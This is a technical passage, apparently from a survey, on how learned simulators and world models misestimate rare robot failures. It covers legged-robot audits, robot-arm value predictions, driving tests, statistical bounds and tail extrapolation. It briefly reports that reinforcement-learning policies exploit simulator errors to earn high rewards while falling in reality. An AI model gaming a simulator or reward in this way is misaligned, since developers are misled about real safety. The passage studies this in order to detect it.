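A failure missing from the simulator does more damage when developers train a policy inside it, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the simulator rewards. Singh measured this for the ANYmal D walking robot. The released recording has no falls, and a thigh touches the ground in only one of its 10,000 rows.

Singh trained several simulators on this recording, trained a policy in each of three of them, and then ran the policies in a MuJoCo physics model of the robot. In the learned simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In the physics model, each of the three policies fell in all 80 episodes. These policies earned rewards of 3.8 to 5.1 in their own simulators. A policy trained in the simulator that the system's makers released earned a lower reward in that simulator, 2.1, but fell in only 10% of the physics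 episodes.

Part of the problem is the second network, which predicts whether the robot has fallen. Singh gave it the true history of states leading up to real falls, so that errors in the predicted motion could not affect the result. It predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in 0% to 12% of cases. Singh also tested the released model, whose training data were not published, on eight falls by its own policy, and it missed all of them.

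The policies also moved into states that the recording doesn't cover. Their simulated states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the makers' own walking policy. Singh describes this as reinforcement learning finding the region where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour. A search for failures instead moves towards conditions that are dangerous in the simulator, so nothing would steer it to where these policies fell.

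The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. The training recording is simulated, the physics model is hand-built, and Singh ran nothing on hardware. The recording contains only about 0.13% as many transitions (single time steps) as the 6 million that the makers report using. The physics model does not make every policy fall, since the makers' own policy fell there in only one of 80 episodes. The audit therefore shows what a short recording of flawless walking leaves out, but it is weaker evidence about learned simulators trained on better data.

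### High scores for actions that fail

Researchers can test a learned simulator of a robot arm by giving it actions that they know will fail. Xu and colleagues did this with Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts a robot's actions, the images that will follow, and a value that should be high when the task will succeed. They took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and altered the actions, for example by loosening the grip or opening the gripper too early. They then ran each altered sequence in the physics simulator to check whether it failed.

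They measure optimism as the share of failing sequences to which the model gives a value above 0.5. The released model did this for 79% of 484 failing sequences. The average value was 0.601 for failing sequences and 0.603 for their successful counterparts, so the value carried almost no information about the outcome.

Some world models produce only video. For these, Xu and colleagues compare the last generated image with recorded images of how the successful and failing sequences really ended:

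s = d(generated, failed outcome) − d(generated, successful outcome),

where d is the mean squared distance between compressed versions of two images. A positive s means that the generated image looks more like the success. Visual optimism is the share of failing sequences with a positive s.

Yang and colleagues compared 12 configurations of world models. They changed the robot's actions in six ways that should cause a failure, including a weak grip, an early release and a slip while carrying. Vision-language models then judged whether the generated video showed the failure. These judges had agreed with human annotators on more than 85% of held-out samples. The score, called failure preservation, is 100 for a model that always shows the failure and 0 for one that always shows success. Scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2.

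The range partly reflects how the models receive their instructions. Six take a string of numbers, as a robot policy would produce, and scored between 12.8 and 48.7. The other six take a sentence, so the test described the failure to them in words, and they scored between 30.8 and 87.2. Running a policy inside a world model requires a model that responds to numbers, and the best of those reproduced fewer than half of the failures. The top scorer, Wan 2.1, also completed only 58% of ordinary tasks, so some of its score may come from failing too often in general.

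Further training on successful demonstrations can remove much of a world model's ability to show failures. Adapting the smaller version of DreamDojo to a particular humanoid robot in this way raised its completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but lowered its failure preservation from 48.7 to 23.1. The larger version, with seven times as many parameters, scored 12.8 on failure preservation both before and after the adaptation. Adapting a general world model to one's own robot with demonstrations is a normal step before using it for tests.

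### Failures of the wrong kind

In the arm studies above, the researchers supplied the failing actions. In *WorldFailBench*, the policy chooses its own actions based on the generated images, and failures are common. In one task, a robot must arrange three blocks by size. One policy failed at an identifiable stage of this task in 88% of episodes in the reference physics simulator, and in 76% to 100% of episodes in the seven world models.

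The world models often showed the policy failing at a different stage than the physics simulator did. In the simulator, the policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of episodes and failed to place a block in 16%. In the DreamDojo world model, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would work on the robot's placing when grasping was the main problem.

The benchmark measures such errors by separating planning failures, where the robot attempts the wrong thing, from execution failures, where it attempts the right thing but fails to do it. For each policy and task, it computes the share of all episodes that end in each type of failure, then averages the absolute differences between the world model and the reference. Suppose a policy has planning failures in 30% of real episodes and execution failures in 20%, while the shares in the world model are 10% and 40%.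 The success rate is 50% in both, but the error is 20 percentage points.

Across 20 tasks and five policies in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, the average error ranged from 15.9 points for the best world model to 33.5 for the worst. Comparing two runs of the physics simulator gave an error of 6.1 points, so chance explains only part of the world models' error.

Failures also depend on small changes in a scene. The benchmark varied one thing at a time, such as an object's position in steps of 4 cm or its angle in steps of 20 degrees, to find pairs of neighbouring conditions where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. It then tested the seven world models on 60 of these pairs. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the change in success rate.

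In one pair, a policy for picking up a bottle always succeeded when the bottle was turned 60 degrees and always failed when it was turned 80. Two of the seven models showed a drop in success, of only 20 points each, while four showed an improvement and one showed no change.

The 95.2% figure shows that the models put little of the drop in success rate where it really occurs, which is a problem for a tester who wants to know when a policy stops working. It doesn't show that policies never fail abruptly in these models. The benchmark chose pairs where the success rate in the physics simulator changes sharply, so a world model with an equally sharp boundary a few centimetres away would show little change at the chosen pair and count as understating it.

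The benchmark's makers fine-tuned all seven models on expert data, much as in the DreamDojo case, but didn't test whether that caused the errors.

### Repairing a simulator with failures

The neutral world model suggests an obvious remedy, which is to train on failures. Xu and colleagues tried it on released robot models without changing their design or training objective. Their method has four steps:

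1. Take a successful demonstration and keep its actions up to a chosen moment.
2. Change the actions after that moment in one of six ways borrowed from Yang and colleagues, at several levels of severity.
3. Execute each changed sequence in the physics simulator, or on the real robot, and record whether it fails.
4. Train the model further on the failures, on the changed sequences that still succeeded, and on its original data.

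Each changed sequence starts like a success, so the data contain pairs close to the matched pairs described above. For LIBERO, Xu and colleagues took failures only from the Goal group of tasks but also tested the model on three other groups. The table compares the repaired model with one that had the same amount of further training on the original data alone. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

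| Task group | Failures rated as successes | Successes rated as failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.48 → 0.49 |

The repair worked best on the tasks the failures came from and partly carried over to Spatial and Object. It did nothing for LIBERO-10, where the model gives nearly every sequence a low value, including 99% of the successful ones. The model therefore shows almost no optimism on LIBERO-10, and a tester who measured only optimism would rank this group as the model's best.

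The 30.2% for Goal is also the best of four training runs, which ranged up to 43.0% and averaged 37.9%.

The outcome labels have to be right. When Xu and colleagues labelled every changed sequence as a failure without checking, 580 successes got the wrong label. The resulting model rated a smaller share of its training failures as successes than the model trained on checked labels (10.3% against 16.9%), but it also gave real successes an average value of only 0.147. It predicted lower values overall without getting much better at telling successes from failures.

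The source of the failures mattered too. In a shorter training run, 140 failures made by altering demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successes and failures. With 140 failures from the policy's own rollouts, the gap was only 0.014. This fits the argument about pairs but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing.

Xu and colleagues repeated the repair on a physical arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. The repaired model trained on 90 failed sequences and 55 successful ones, and the comparison model trained on 31 of the successful ones. Over two rounds of tests with 15 failing sequences each, 27 of the comparison model's 30 predictions looked like success, compared with 10 of the repaired model's 30. In the first round, the image-distance score counted six of the repaired model's 15 predictions as successful, but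 three human raters judged none of them successful, so the score overstates how often the repaired model still wrongly predicts success. Applying the cup repair before adapting the model to a new task, picking up a cube, gave almost no improvement.

Transfer between kinds of failure was just as uneven. The repair greatly improved AUROC for weak grips (from 0.45 to 0.86), early releases and tilted wrists, but barely changed it for objects that slip while the robot carries them or for a gripper that shakes on contact. When Xu and colleagues left one kind of failure at a time out of training, the model still improved somewhat on unseen weak grips and early releases. But in one of two test sets, the share of wrist-tilt failures it rated as successes rose from 57.6% to 69.7%.

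This problem is worst for rare-event testing, because the failures that matter are often ones nobody has thought of. The changed demonstrations contain only the six kinds of mistake on the researchers' list. Santhosh and colleagues at NVIDIA start from recorded failures instead. They trained a world model on successful and failed runs of a two-armed robot that handles reels of electronic parts, then used it to generate clips that put the robot's motion from a failed run into the scene of a successful one. Their 108 attempts produced 75 clips of failures, 69 of which showed the intended kind. The method can place a few dozen failures in many more scenes, but every clip still starts from a failure that someone has already recorded.

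### What failure data buys and what it costs

The gain is clearest for failures similar to those in the training data. The neutral world model generated seven to ten times as many of the imminent crashes as the other two models, and the repaired arm models missed far fewer weak grips than the originals. No sampling method could have recovered those failures from the original models.

These changes also make some safe runs look like failures. For the neutral world model, false collisions rose from 2% to 8% on uneventful clips from the accident footage, or from one clip of 50 to four. With so few clips, the true rate behind the 8% could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. In the arm models, the share of successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38% on the Goal tasks and from 35% to 68% for tilted wrists. The wrist-tilt repair thus caught more failures largely by lowering the value of everything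 that involved a tilted wrist.

An experiment with a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart shows when the false alarms occur. At 30 moments before the dummy started to cross the road and 30 after, a world model generated one video of the van driving on and one of it braking, and a scoring rule chose between them. After the dummy had started, the rule chose to brake all 30 times with the neutral world model but only 9 times with Vista. Before that, it correctly chose to keep driving all 30 times with Vista and 27 times with the neutral world model. The three errors all came at the last moment before the crossing, when the picture was most ambiguous.

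Training on many crashes would probably cause errors at such moments. If a situation ends in a crash one time in a thousand, and the training set over-represents crashes a thousandfold, a model that fits the training set perfectly will generate a crash half the time. The training set acts like a proposal distribution without importance weights. Adding weights could in principle correct the distortion, but the neutral world model's training loss has none, and two-fifths of its training clips are crashes.

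Singh's audit includes a more extreme case, with new simulators trained on 6 million transitions from the physics model. A quarter of the transitions came from policies that often fell, and a fifth from noisy or random motion. Half of the episodes also had altered physics. The makers' walking policy, which fell once in 80 episodes in the physics model, fell in 15.5% of episodes inside the new simulator, and in 26.6% after the simulator had trained twice as long. Policies trained in these simulators still didn't walk. Singh traced part of the problem to badly scaled data and too little training, so this is weak evidence against using failure data. It does show that adding falls to the training data isn't enough to make a simulator reproduce them at the right rate.

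When the simulator and the policy are the same network, the repair can also damage the policy. Cosmos Policy both predicts the future and chooses the robot's actions. After 5,000 steps of training that included grasping failures, it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a pair of doors in 23 of 30, down from 30. After 20,000 steps it had mostly recovered, opening the drawer in 26 attempts and closing the doors in 29.

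Some false alarms are acceptable in a failure search as long as the tester checks each failure in the reference environment, but an estimate of the failure rate is much more sensitive to them. On routine city driving, none of the three driving models generated more than one false collision in 100 clips. If the true rate of false collisions were 1% and one clip in a million ended in a real collision, false collisions would outnumber real ones by 10,000 to one. By the 3/n rule, showing that false collisions are rarer than one in a million would take three million clips without one. The neutral world model needs 23 seconds on one graphics processor to generate each clip, so this would take more than two years.

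## How far can a small simulator error move the computed probability?

A simulator that does produce a failure may still produce it far too often or too rarely. For very rare failures, a small error in the simulator is enough to cause this.

In the ten-push example, the robot falls if the sum of the pushes exceeds 15, and p_fail is 1.05 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose a simulator is trained on records of the pushes and its pushes have a standard deviation of 0.9 rather than 1. A sum of 15 is then 5.27 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.74. A tester who runs 540 rollouts from a proposal with mean 1.5 gets an estimate of about 6.8 × 10⁻⁸, with a standard error of 0.7 × 10⁻⁸. The true value is 15 times higher, nearly 140 standard errors away.

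Running a hundred times as many rollouts would shrink the standard error tenfold but leave the estimate essentially unchanged. The standard error measures only how much the result would vary if the tester repeated the sampling in the same simulator. The estimate would be just as wrong if the simulator modeled the pushes correctly but understated their effect on the robot by 10%.

| Learned standard deviation | Computed p_fail | Compared with the true value |
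|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 15 times too low |
| 0.95 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 times too low |
| 0.99 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 21% too low |
| 1.01 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 26% too high |
| 1.10 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.7 times too high |

Near the true value, each 1% error in the standard deviation changes the computed probability by about 23%. The change would be 10% for a failure that happens once in a thousand rollouts and 2% for one that happens once in ten. A simulator that gives nearly correct probabilities for common failures can therefore still be badly wrong about rare ones.

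The rows for 0.99 and 1.01 are encouraging, though. A standard deviation fitted to m recorded pushes has a relative error of about 1/√(2m), so 5,000 pushes, or 500 rollouts, determine it to within about 1%. Those 500 rollouts would almost certainly contain no fall, but they would still be enough to estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within about a quarter of its true value. This works because a typical fall consists of ten pushes of about 1.5, and pushes of that size are common in the records, although ten in one rollout are rare.

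The extrapolation relies on the pushes being normal and independent. If every pair of pushes had a correlation of 0.01, the true probability would be 2.6 times higher. 500 rollouts give the average correlation only to within about 0.007.

A neural network's training objective can cause the same kind of error. Singh found that the released training code for the ANYmal robot's simulator computes the noise loss by drawing a random sample from the predicted distribution and squaring its distance from the recorded value. On average this equals (μ − y)² + σ², where μ is the predicted mean, σ the predicted standard deviation and y the recorded value, so the loss is lowest when σ is zero, whatever the data. On synthetic data with known noise, the network's σ was 22 times too small. With a standard likelihood loss, σ was 0.98 of the right value, which in the push example would still make p_fail 38%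 too low.

Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured how such errors grow with rarity. They trained a diffusion model on draws from a mixture of seven normal distributions, for which the true probabilities are known. They then estimated the probabilities of rare events using a method related to splitting that steers the model's samples towards the event and corrects for the steering with weights. The estimates stayed within 4% of the learned model's probabilities, but those probabilities were too high by 4% for an event of probability 6.9 × 10⁻³, 8% at 1.3 × 10⁻³, 15% at 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 23% at 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

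The number of steps a diffusion model takes to generate each sample also changes the computed probability. With an exact formula in place of the trained network, one standard solver overestimated the probability of the rarest of these events by 64% with 10 steps, 7% with 100 and under 1% with 1,000.

Subedi and colleagues also applied their method to a learned emulator of a climate model to estimate the chance of extremely hot and dry Julys in the Pacific Northwest. The estimates were within 4% of those from ten million plain draws, and at the rarest level they took about 1,400 times less computation. The plain draws came from the same emulator, so this agreement supports the accuracy of the sampling method but doesn't show whether the emulator itself is accurate.

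### Adding up the error step by step

The usual guarantee for a learned simulator starts from its error in a single step. The measure is the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

The densities of a push with standard deviation 1 and one with standard deviation 0.9 cross at ±0.948. The narrower distribution puts 0.051 more probability between these points.

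To extend this to a whole rollout, suppose reality and the simulator run side by side. Whenever they are in the same state, their random draws can be matched so that they go to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e, where e is the largest one-step distance. The chance that they separate within T steps is therefore at most Te. If they stay together, they either both fail or both succeed, so their failure probabilities differ by at most Te. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves a version of this bound. In the example, the bound is 10 × 0.051, or about 0.5, so the true failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about one half. That range doesn't help estimate a probability near 10⁻⁶.

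Lobel and Parr (2024) tighten the bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* by tracking the probability that the two runs still share. At least a fraction 1 − e of this shared probability remains after each step, so the distance after T steps is at most 1 − (1 − e)^T, which is 0.41 here. They also show that no tighter bound is possible if e is all we know about the model's error. Their example has one state that the real system never leaves, but that the model leaves with probability e at each step. If leaving counts as failure, the true failure probability is zero and the model's is exactly 1 − (1 − e)^T.

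In the push example, the exact total variation distance between the two distributions of whole rollouts is 0.18. This is smaller than either bound but just as uninformative, because total variation measures an absolute difference in probability. Guaranteeing an error below 10⁻⁶ over ten steps would require a one-step distance below 10⁻⁷, and fitting the standard deviation that closely would take about 12 trillion recorded pushes.

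Bounds of this kind are useful when the tolerated risk is larger. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, estimate an agent's environment from data and override any action with too high a risk of a later safety violation. If the tolerated risk is 5%, an error of half a percentage point is acceptable. For rarer failures, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that improvements have to come from how the simulator is trained, since a tighter analysis is impossible.

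### The same calculation with KL divergence

The KL divergence, which the cross-entropy method minimises, might seem better suited to rare events because it compares probabilities by their ratio. Here it is the average log ratio of the true density to the simulator's over real rollouts, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Suppose the simulator reports a failure probability p and the truth is r. Sorting rollouts into failures and safe runs throws information away, which can only lower the divergence D. So

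r · ln(r/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.

Take p = 10⁻⁶ and D = 0.01 nats, a very close fit. At r = 1.57 × 10⁻³, the first term is 0.0116 and the second is −0.0016, for a total of 0.0100. Any larger r violates the inequality. If a simulator is within 0.01 nats of the truth and gives a failure rate of one in a million, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.6 × 10⁻³, or one in 640.

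The true failure rate would have that value if something the simulator makes almost impossible knocked the robot over in one rollout out of 640, and the simulator matched reality exactly in all the others. To guarantee that the true rate is at most twice the reported one, the divergence would have to be below 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

The simulator with a standard deviation of 0.9 is 0.012 nats from the truth per push and 0.119 per rollout. Given its computed probability of 6.8 × 10⁻⁸, the inequality bounds the true probability only by 1.1%, about 10,000 times the actual value.

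D is also hard to measure in practice, because a simulator's average log loss on held-out data equals D plus the entropy of the real system, which is unknown. Comparing two simulators on the same data shows which is closer to the truth, but not how close either one is.

### What the records leave out

A fitted distribution also assigns probabilities to pushes larger than any in the records. Those probabilities come from the formula the developer chose, with no data to support them.

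Suppose that in reality one push in a million has size 30, which is enough to make the robot fall regardless of the other nine pushes, and all other pushes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The true failure probability is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A log of 100,000 pushes has a 90% chance of containing no push of size 30. A simulator fitted to such a log can be correct in every respect that the log can test, but the failure probability computed from it will still be 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, about ten times too low.

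Whether missing extremes matter this much depends on how the rare event comes about. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) studies the probability that a sum of n independent draws from one distribution exceeds a high level. It cuts off the distribution above a value u and calculates how much of the probability remains. A simulator that replays recorded disturbances has the same kind of cutoff, where u is the largest disturbance on record.

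For heavy tails, their theorem covers distributions in which the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as a power, x^(−α), with α above 2. A sum of such draws becomes extreme mostly through one very large draw. Let g be the distance from the sum's mean to the high level. If u is no larger than about g/√(ln n), the estimate misses almost all of the probability as n grows. The relative error shrinks to zero if u grows faster than g^β for some β above 1, a condition that requires the records to contain draws larger than g.

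Light tails, such as those of the normal and the exponential, fall off at least exponentially. With such tails, the high level is reached through many draws that are each somewhat larger than usual. If that level grows in proportion to n, a cutoff that grows only like ln n is enough for the relative error to vanish.

These are limits for large n, but the difference is already visible with ten pushes. If the simulator never generates a push above 3.09, which one normal push in a thousand exceeds, the computed p_fail is a little over half its true value. Huang and colleagues made the same cut to heavy-tailed Student's t-distributions with 2.5 and 4 degrees of freedom, which removed nearly all of a probability of about 10⁻⁵.

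They then replaced the known distributions with finite samples, again using sums of ten draws and a target probability near 10⁻⁵. With 100,000 recorded draws, most estimates for light-tailed distributions were within 50% of the truth. For power-law tails, most estimates were still far too low, and even with a million draws, the typical range of estimates only just included the truth.

A log without extreme values is a minor problem if the disturbances have light tails but a fatal one if they have heavy tails. Distributions in between are no safer. The log-normal has a lighter tail than a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, but it gave worse estimates in these tests.

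### Ensembles of simulators

A common way to estimate a simulator's error is to train several simulators and measure how much they disagree. This can work well in the push example. If five simulators each fit their standard deviation to a separate set of 50 pushes, the fitted values scatter by about 10% and the computed probabilities vary by a factor of about a hundred, so the tester can see that the records don't determine the probability.

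The method assumes that the simulators disagree wherever they are wrong. Five simulators trained on logs that contain no shoves all give a shove practically no probability, so their agreement is no evidence that shoves don't happen. The same problem arises if all five use a normal distribution and the true distribution has a heavier tail.

A neural-network ensemble can underestimate its errors even when the spread of its predictions ranks them well. The ANYmal simulator produces five predictions, and Singh compared their spread with the actual error. After 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90, but only 4.6% of outcomes lay within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 after one step, by 31 after 100 and by 42 after 368.

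Part of the cause is that the five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The code also feeds the average prediction back to all five at every step, which stops their differences from building up. Letting each predictor continue from its own output raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%. Five separately trained simulators were twice as well calibrated as the shared design, but still much too confident.

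Singh also tried correcting the spread with a separate multiplier for each number of steps. This brought the one-standard-deviation coverage close to its target, but after 100 steps only 84% of outcomes lay within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, because the errors were heavy-tailed. A correction that works for typical errors can still fail for the large errors that matter for rare failures.

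The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) finds that existing studies don't establish calibration on rare hazards. It adds that an estimate can be calibrated on average but wrong for the plans a planner selects. The same caution applies to importance sampling and failure search, which also select unusual rollouts.

### Worst-case bounds

A tester can instead choose a set of models around the simulator and report the highest failure probability that any of them gives. The simplest set keeps the normal shape and varies the parameters. If the standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the failure probability could range from 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁶. This range is wide but usable, and it holds only if the normal shape is right.

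Larger sets allow any shape within a given distance. The KL calculation above does this, and its bound was too loose to use. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain that KL divergence limits only the average of the log ratio between the two densities. A rare event can sit where that ratio is enormous without moving the average much, so a good bound has to limit the large ratios as well. The Rényi divergences, a family of distances with an adjustable order a > 1, do this. If t(x) is the true density and s(x) the simulator's, the bound is

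r ≤ p^((a−1)/a) · ( ∫ t(x)^a · s(x)^(1−a) dx )^(1/a).

For the simulator with standard deviation 0.9, the Rényi bound is tightest at a ≈ 4.4, where it gives r ≤ 7.9 × 10⁻⁶. That is 7.5 times the true probability, whereas the KL bound was 10,000 times too high. Birrell and colleagues found that the KL bound is usually tighter for common events and the Rényi bound for sufficiently rare ones, and they suggest computing both.

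But the integral contains the true density t(x), and its value depends on the tail that the records don't show. If the true density has a power-law tail and the simulator has a normal tail, the integral is infinite for every a above 1, and the bound is just the trivial one that a probability can't exceed 1. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) gives the same trivial bound when the true model is too far from the reference.

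A tester therefore has to assume how much heavier the true tail could be. Birrell and colleagues call the set of models a modelling choice and describe the result as a stress test. One of their examples is the lifetime of lithium-ion batteries, where very few of the 124 recorded failures are early. The calculation shows how the failure rate changes if the early tail is heavier by a stated amount. It can't show whether the tail is that heavy, so calling the result an upper bound on the true rate would overstate what it shows.

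### Extrapolating from the largest recorded values

With extreme-value theory, the tester can estimate the shape of the tail from the records. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which draws exceed a high cutoff approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale parameter and a shape parameter. The tester fits both parameters to the largest recorded values and uses the fitted curve for anything larger. This assumes that more extreme events continue the pattern of the largest ones recorded.

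Huang and colleagues tested this on sums of draws from a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, with a target probability of 5.7 × 10⁻⁸. They repeatedly resampled the data, refitted the tail each time, and built intervals that should contain the true probability 95% of the time. One method fitted the tail to the largest 5% of the data. Its intervals contained the true probability 87% of the time with 10,000 recorded draws, 30% with 100,000, and never with a million.

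More data made the intervals worse because the generalized Pareto curve is only an approximation at that cutoff, so the extra data narrowed the intervals around a slightly wrong answer. Using only the largest 0.5% of the data restored the coverage to 97% with a million draws, but a tester who doesn't know the answer has no sure way to choose the cutoff.

Resampling the data without fitting the tail did much worse on a similar heavy-tailed problem. With a target near 10⁻⁵, the resulting intervals missed the true probability far too often at every sample size below ten million draws. For normally distributed data, they contained it often enough even with 100 records, because they were up to 10,000 times as wide as the probability itself.

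Huang and colleagues recommend first checking whether the data have a heavy tail. With 10,000 recorded draws, the moment estimator, a standard estimator of the shape parameter, distinguished heavy tails from light ones in all their tests, although it couldn't reliably rank how heavy they were. The estimator uses only the recorded data, so if a log happens to include no shove, it would classify the tail as light.

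If the tail is heavy, they advise collecting well over n/p records, where n is the number of draws in each sum. For ten pushes and a probability of one in a million, that means more than ten million pushes, or a million rollouts of the real robot. That many rollouts would include one fall on average, so collecting enough records to trust the simulator takes about as many rollouts as waiting for the robot to fall.

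## Do failures found in simulation happen in reality?

A tester who only wants examples of failure can tolerate a simulator with wrong probabilities. But the failures must also happen in reality, and a search tends to return failures that happen only in the simulator.

Suppose a simulated robot can fall in two ways. One has a simulated probability of 10⁻⁶ and can also happen to the real robot. The other has a simulated probability of 10⁻⁵ and exists only because of a fault in the simulator. If a tester samples failures in proportion to their simulated probability, as the ideal proposal distribution does, 10 out of 11 will be spurious on average. The fault affects only one ordinary rollout in 100,000, so a routine accuracy check would almost certainly miss it.

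A failure search that uses an optimiser can return only failures that don't happen in reality. In the ten-push example, the real robot falls when the sum S of the pushes exceeds 15. Suppose the simulator also models the robot's feet badly when the pushes alternate in direction, so that the simulated robot also falls when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − … − x₁₀ exceeds 13.5, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁵. The most likely spurious fall, ten alternating pushes of size 1.35, has over eight times the probability density of the most likely real fall, ten equal pushes of 1.5. A search for the most likely failure therefore always returns the spurious one. A gradient search that starts with every push at zero also finds the spurious fall, because it is closer (a margin of 13.5 against 15). Repeating the gradient search from randomly drawn pushes would help, since about 37% of the runs would end at the real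 fall.

Random errors in a simulator can produce spurious failures even without a specific fault. Suppose the simulated margin is off by a random amount in each rollout, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The real margin varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 3.16, so the simulator is fairly accurate. Yet the simulated robot falls three times in a million rollouts, compared with once for the real robot, and only 24% of the simulated falls are real. The real robot barely stays up in many more rollouts than it falls in, so the errors add more falls than they remove. If the real robot fell once in ten rollouts, the same errors would leave 75% of the simulated falls real.

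### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how far a tester can rely on a search. Precision is the share of the failures the search finds that also occur in the reference environment. Recall is the share of failures in the reference environment that the search finds. In the example with random errors, precision is 24% if the tester samples failures in proportion to their probability. The simulator reproduces 70% of the real falls, so recall can't exceed 70%, and it will be lower if the search misses some of those.

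Testers can measure precision by repeating a random sample of the found failures in the reference environment, which is straightforward but laborious. Recall is harder to measure because real failures are rare among rollouts that look safe in simulation. In the example, about one in three million such rollouts would end in a real fall, so repeating a few hundred of them would almost certainly reveal no falls. Testers need real failures collected without using the simulator, such as the dashcam crashes used to test the driving world models.

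Both rates depend on whether a simulated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real execution would have. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, calls this property outcome preservation. Where no real execution exists, testers sometimes ask a person to judge the generated video. A viewer can reject a clip in which an object appears from nowhere, but is unlikely to notice that the simulated gripper holds on slightly too well.

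### From a simulator to a test track

An early experiment measured both kinds of error on a real car, using a simulator built by hand rather than learned from data. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made a digital copy of a Californian test track from laser scans and photographs. They ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, through a simulated right turn at a junction where a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. For each of 1,294 simulations, they drew three values at random from fixed ranges: the delay before the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in about 2% of runs.

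They then repeated seven of the tests on the track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. In simulation, F1 and F2 had been unsafe, M1 to M3 had been safe but similar to unsafe tests, and S1 and S2 had been safe by a comfortable distance.

| Test | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
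| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

In the two tests that had failed in simulation, five of the eight track runs were unsafe, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. In the other five tests, one of 15 runs was unsafe, a near miss in M3. The precision is therefore 63%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 91%, but this interval is too narrow because the eight runs repeat only two tests. Both tests produced at least two unsafe runs, so precision would be two out of two if it measured only whether each failure can happen in reality.

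Runs of the same test varied a lot, partly because the track tests did not reproduce the simulated conditions exactly. The dummy's platform could not start itself at a set time, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. To separate the effect of these timing differences from simulator errors, the researchers simulated each run again five times, using the actual timings from the recordings. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not capture the effect of a slight uphill slope. The five simulations also differed from one another despite identical settings. When a simulated failure doesn't recur on the track, the cause may therefore be the staging, chance or the simulator, and a single repeat isn't enough to determine which.

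A simulated car and a real one may also come too close to a pedestrian for different reasons. The researchers used the track recordings to work out what went wrong in the real runs. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking.

Eight people took half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to do about 25 runs. The researchers also skipped a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, because they were hard to stage with the equipment. Precision measured this way applies to the failures that are easy to stage, which may be more or less realistic than the rest.

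### Shapes, lighting and video

Failures that depend on an object's shape are easier to reproduce in reality, because a tester can 3D-print the object. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot arm fail. The method moves a few points on the surface of a 3D model of the object, such as a USB plug, and bends the rest of the surface to follow. It then runs the robot's policy on many versions in Isaac Gym, a hand-written physics simulator, keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, alters them and repeats. Goel and colleagues call the resulting shapes CrashShapes.

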